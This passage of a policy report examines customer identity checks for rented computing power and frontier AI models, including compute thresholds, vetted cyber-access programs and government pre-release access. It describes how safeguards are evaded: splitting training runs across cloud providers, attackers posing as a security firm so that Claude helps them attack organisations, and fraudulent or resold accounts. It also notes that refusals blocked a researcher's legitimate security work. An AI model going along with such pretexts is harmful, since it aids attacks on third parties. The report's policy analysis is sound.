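The scheme needs a threshold, so that it covers frontier developers and leaves out a student who rents one chip. Egan and Heim would count the total number of calculations:

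operations = chips × seconds × top speed of each chip × share of top speed achieved

They suggested starting at the level of computing power used for the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The example below uses 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The example's other figures are illustrative.

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips. Each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice, so it does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Egan and Heim propose that the cloud company set warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold.

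| Point in the run | Chip-hours used | Day |
|---|---|---|
| First warning (50%) | 35 million | 72 |
| Second warning (80%) | 56 million | 116 |
| Threshold (100%) | 69 million | 145 |

At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million by the time it reached the threshold. Customers usually negotiate orders of that size with a sales team, so the cloud company would normally know about the run before it began. The warnings are for customers who add computing power gradually.

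Cloud companies already count chip-hours for billing, so they would not need to look at a customer's data or code. But they may not know how close to top speed the chips are running. If the company in this example assumed that every chip ran at top speed, its count of operations would reach the threshold on day 58 instead of day 145. A rule would therefore have to specify how to convert chip-hours into operations.

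Experiments and failed attempts also count toward a customer's total. Egan and Heim estimate that a project can use two to four times as much computing as the final training run, so a developer could cross the threshold even if its final training run is well below it.

#### Ways around the threshold

Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers responded by splitting large sums into smaller ones. AI developers could split their computing work in the same way. A customer who divided the example run equally among three cloud companies would use a third of the threshold at each, which is too little to trigger even the first warning.

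Splitting a training run makes it less efficient, because training works best on one large group of closely linked chips. Egan and Heim also propose that cloud companies compare customer lists. Antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another, but the companies could use a cryptographic method that finds the customers they share without revealing the others.

A more basic problem is that the threshold measures a project's size, which is only a rough guide to its danger. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some small, specialized models already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* adds that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and that cheap further training can change what a finished model can do. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year,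 an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take a quarter of that in 2026. To deal with this, Egan and Heim would have the government review the threshold regularly.

Egan and Heim expected the scheme to cost little because it would affect a few customers of a few rich companies. Banks' experience with enforcement is less encouraging. They report that regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

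### The Commerce Department's unfinished rule

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would give US cloud companies two main duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC, AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). They would have to run a program to identify foreign customers and report transactions with foreigners that could result in the training of a large AI model. The duties would also extend to foreign resellers of US cloud services, and Commerce could restrict customers from particular countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

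Egan and Heim proposed checking only very large customers, wherever they were based. Commerce's proposed rule would have required checks on foreign customers of any size, because its Bureau of Industry and Security also wanted to stop foreign hackers from using American servers. A cloud company cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for information, so the rule would have affected Americans too. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned clients that the duties could be burdensome and noted that the rule's definition of a cloud service included companies that speed up the delivery of web pages or look up internet addresses.

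Commerce accepted comments until April 29, 2024, and does not appear to have issued a final rule since. The proposal relied on President Trump's January 2021 order, which told Commerce to make cloud companies verify foreign customers, and President Biden's October 2023 order, which added the reports on AI training. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the Biden order as defunct, because Trump revoked it in January 2025. Commerce would therefore need a new order to require the training reports, though it can still rely on the 2021 order for the identity checks.

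#### Renting chips that cannot be exported

Export rules still leave the gap that Egan and Heim described. IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, says the controls on selling advanced chips to China "do not clearly reach" the same computing power when a customer rents it through the cloud. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control such rentals. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. The bill does not specify a customer check, but cloud companies would need some way to identify any foreign customers they had to refuse.

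In May 2025 the Commerce Department issued guidance under the existing rules. It warned cloud companies that they might need a license if they knew a Chinese customer would train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Export law treats deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, so a company could not escape the rules by choosing not to ask about a customer's plans.

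The same month, the Trump administration abandoned the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* described the replacement's form and timing as unclear and listed options ranging from a stricter global system to controls aimed at places where smuggling is common.

### Identity checks at AI companies

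AI companies have moved faster than regulators. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organizations to verify themselves before they could use some of its models through an API. The analyst Avivah Litan said the check covered the organization and not its individual users (IT Brew, *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts*, 2025). Microsoft and Google offer tools that let a business decide which of its employees can use a model, but those tools do not check whether the business itself is genuine.

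Anthropic asks some users for a government identity document and a selfie. It does not accept photocopies, screenshots, student cards or digital driver's licenses. The company Persona collects and holds the images. According to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification*, Anthropic asks for verification for "certain capabilities" and as part of routine platform checks, so most users may never have to provide it.

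#### Vetted access for security work

OpenAI and Anthropic run stricter checks for cybersecurity. Their ordinary models refuse some requests that could help either a defender or an attacker, such as testing whether a flaw in a program is exploitable. Both companies relax some of these refusals for customers they have approved.

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
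| Levels of access | Defense, Red Team and Specialized | Blue and Red |
| Who can apply | Business and API customers for any level; most paying individuals and teams for Defense only | Individuals and organizations |
| Main extra condition | The customer must let Anthropic keep its data | Individuals must log in with a hardware security key |

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes the three levels of access, which replaced a single level. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, applicants may have to describe their organization, its security skills and the defensive work they plan to do, and approval is not automatic. OpenAI also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists the account checks for individuals.

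Since September 1, 2026, individual members of OpenAI's trusted cyber access program have had to use a security key as well as pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members without a key can still use ChatGPT but return to the standard level of access. The key makes it harder for a thief to take over an approved customer's account. Telephone providers also face such takeovers.

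Anthropic has also dealt with part of the problem that Lingo failed to solve. Lingo knew its direct customer but not the caller behind it. Similarly, many people use Claude, Anthropic's model, through another company's coding tool. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* explains that they can get vetted access only by linking the tool to an Anthropic account and applying directly. People who use only the tool's ordinary features do not have to do this. Anthropic does not offer its Specialized level through other companies' tools.

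Checking an applicant's identity does not show what they will do. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the company does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse, and that they work alongside its other safeguards.

#### Biology

The companies have published less about vetted access for biologists. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it was developing rules to give approved institutions fuller help with biological research. An identity check could work well for a university laboratory, whose existence and work are easy to confirm, but it would be less useful for an independent researcher. A mistake could also be more serious than in telephony, because one detailed answer might be enough to help someone cause great harm.

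### Privacy and researchers' access

An AI company can know more about a verified user than a phone company does, because it may have a name, a face and the text of private conversations about illness, politics or work, while a phone company has a name and a list of numbers called. According to TechRadar, some Claude users worry that a company might store their identity data and use it for other purposes.

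Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that the company collects the minimum it needs and never shares the data for marketing. It will still hand over data in response to a valid legal demand. Because Persona, the verification provider, holds the documents, a hacker who broke into Anthropic's systems would not find them there, but Persona becomes a more attractive target. The best protection is to ask few people for documents, which is easier for AI companies than for phone companies because only a small share of AI users need the riskiest features.

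Vetted access also requires some customers to give up privacy they already had. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for its security program, says that businesses with contracts under which Anthropic keeps none of their requests are not currently eligible. This condition makes sense for catching misuse, because investigators cannot review requests that Anthropic did not keep. But a firm that tests banks' defenses may have promised its clients not to let anyone else store their confidential information.

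Security researchers complain about refusals too. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes how Claude blocked Helton's security work without warning. He applied to the program and got approval within a few days. That delay is tolerable for a planned project but could matter during an attack. His is only one case, and approved applicants are more likely to have an established record. OpenAI's interest in an applicant's wider contribution to cybersecurity could favor large firms over talented amateurs.

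The companies' best reply is that vetting can widen access. If a company cannot tell defenders from attackers, it must either help both or refuse both. OpenAI says its checks let it offer riskier capabilities to more defenders than it otherwise could. Vetting widens access to tools that OpenAI would otherwise have withheld from everyone, but not to abilities that all users had before the checks began.

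### Government access before release

The US government has also begun to influence who gets frontier models first. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, published as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), called for a voluntary framework with three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, whether it is a "covered frontier model."
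2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order says that it does not authorize a mandatory license. But ten days later, Commerce used export controls to order Anthropic to block every foreign national from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. The Commerce order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Access returned on July 1.

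This episode supports customer checks, because a company that knew each user's nationality could have kept serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they needed such controls. But an ordinary identity check might not have been enough, because Anthropic accepts driver's licenses, which do not usually prove citizenship. Sorting users by nationality would also have cut off foreign researchers and honest customers in allied countries.

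On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says that the government vetted the partners, but OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was taking part. Vetting would let officials choose a company's customers rather than just receive a list of them. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. In July the administration approved a wider launch.

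Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that it was unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. He argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) that the threat of export controls makes cooperation voluntary in name only. He points out that secret rules could let an administration call one political party a trusted partner and exclude the other. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to set the terms and courts to review them.

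Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum share some of his concerns. The free-market James Madison Institute warns that a government chokepoint will become a political tool, and prefers voluntary testing by an office in the Commerce Department. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully require a license without authority from Congress. RUSI, a British defense think tank, objects in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that decisions about access are moving from open politics into national security.

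Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open-weight models. A Chinese developer that publishes its model has no reason to join a voluntary American program.

### False accounts, stolen credentials and resold access

Evidence on how people get around AI companies' checks comes mostly from the companies themselves. They report cases they caught, so the evidence leaves out undetected evasion, as the telephone enforcement cases do.

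**False accounts.** In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 each. A busy programmer could reach that number, so Anthropic had to link the accounts to see the pattern. It also described a reselling network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for training with those of ordinary customers.

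In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and succeeded in a few cases. The attackers told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm. A program that vets applicants might have asked them for proof, but an attacker with a state's resources could probably supply convincing documents.

In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft alleged that a group had used stolen customer credentials to access its AI services and had sold that access to others. Stricter identity checks on those customers would not have helped, because they were genuine. A hardware key protects a person's login, but business software often connects with a secret code instead, and a thief who has the code may not need the login.

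The newest evidence on resellers comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which on November 24, 2026, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available attack software combined with either cheap, capable open models or illegal resellers of API access. The NCSC's own post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is addressed to organizations that need to defend themselves.

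The report confirms that attackers can avoid an AI company's customer check by using resold access or open models, but it gives no figures for either. AI companies could reduce the attacks by finding and closing resellers' accounts if most attackers used resold access, but this would do little if most used open models. The NCSC also said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Better defenses may therefore help more against these attacks than better identity checks.

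Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many people apply for vetted access, how many are refused or how many misuse the access once approved. An outside researcher could test the checks much as Consumer Reports tested voice-cloning companies, but only with the AI company's consent, because falsely applying for hacking tools would raise legal and safety problems that cloning a colleague's voice does not.

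### How long a check on the best models can help

An identity check can keep an ability from someone who fails it only until an open-weight model offers the same ability. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its files, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

A Lawfare essay places the leading Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Kimi, at or near the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity.

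A person who fails an identity check must wait roughly until a downloadable model offers similar help, unless they buy resold access. A six-month delay could be valuable if software makers used it to find and repair flaws before attackers had the same tools. It would help much less against a danger that nobody can repair in that time.

Demand for open models has grown quickly. The Lawfare essay reports that Chinese open-weight models made up under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024. In 2026 they made up about 61% of use among its top models. OpenRouter's customers chose a service built for switching between models, so they are not typical of all AI users. Nearly all of them presumably have honest purposes.

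People who use an open-weight model through OpenRouter still depend on a company that could check who they are. They can avoid this by running the model themselves, but the largest open-weight models need far more hardware than the voice models that run on a home computer, so many people would have to rent it. Egan and Heim's scheme would not detect these renters, because eight chips running for a day use 192 chip-hours, or about 0.0003% of the threshold in the earlier example. Egan and Heim designed the scheme to find developers who train models, and left people who run them for later work.

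### AI services compared with the phone network

The facts that determined how well customer checks worked in telephony look different for AI.

| | Phone calls | Rented computing power | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | More than 10,000 companies in the FCC's register | A few very large US cloud companies and some smaller ones | Three US leaders, plus several other US and Chinese developers |
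| Main substitute | Another provider or a messaging app | Owned chips or a foreign cloud company | An open-weight model |
| What the supplier can record | Numbers, times and volume | Chip types, chip-hours and how the chips are linked | The full text of requests and answers, unless a contract forbids keeping it |
| Where misuse shows | Mostly in volume | In volume | In volume or in a single exchange |

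Frontier models have the fewest suppliers. The Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also developing such models in the United States. For computing power, Egan and Heim listed Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle among the largest providers in 2023, and specialists such as CoreWeave have grown since. Resellers add more suppliers to both markets. Egan and Heim also cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide had enough electrical power for a large training run, although only a minority had the right chips.

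An AI company's records can reveal much more than a phone company's. Ellis's phone provider could see that he called Joan but did not listen to the call, whereas an AI company can scan each request as it arrives and refuse to answer, which lets it stop some misuse without knowing who the user is. A cloud company knows less than an AI company does. It can see that a customer has linked thousands of chips in a way that suits training, but some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to look at the customer's data.

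Disconnection also works differently in AI than in telephone service. An AI company can close a user's account, and a cloud company can cut off a customer, including an AI company that rents its chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that it could restrict an entire model within a day. But there is no public register under which AI companies must refuse a customer that one of them has banned, and no traceback system under which a reseller must name the person behind a request.
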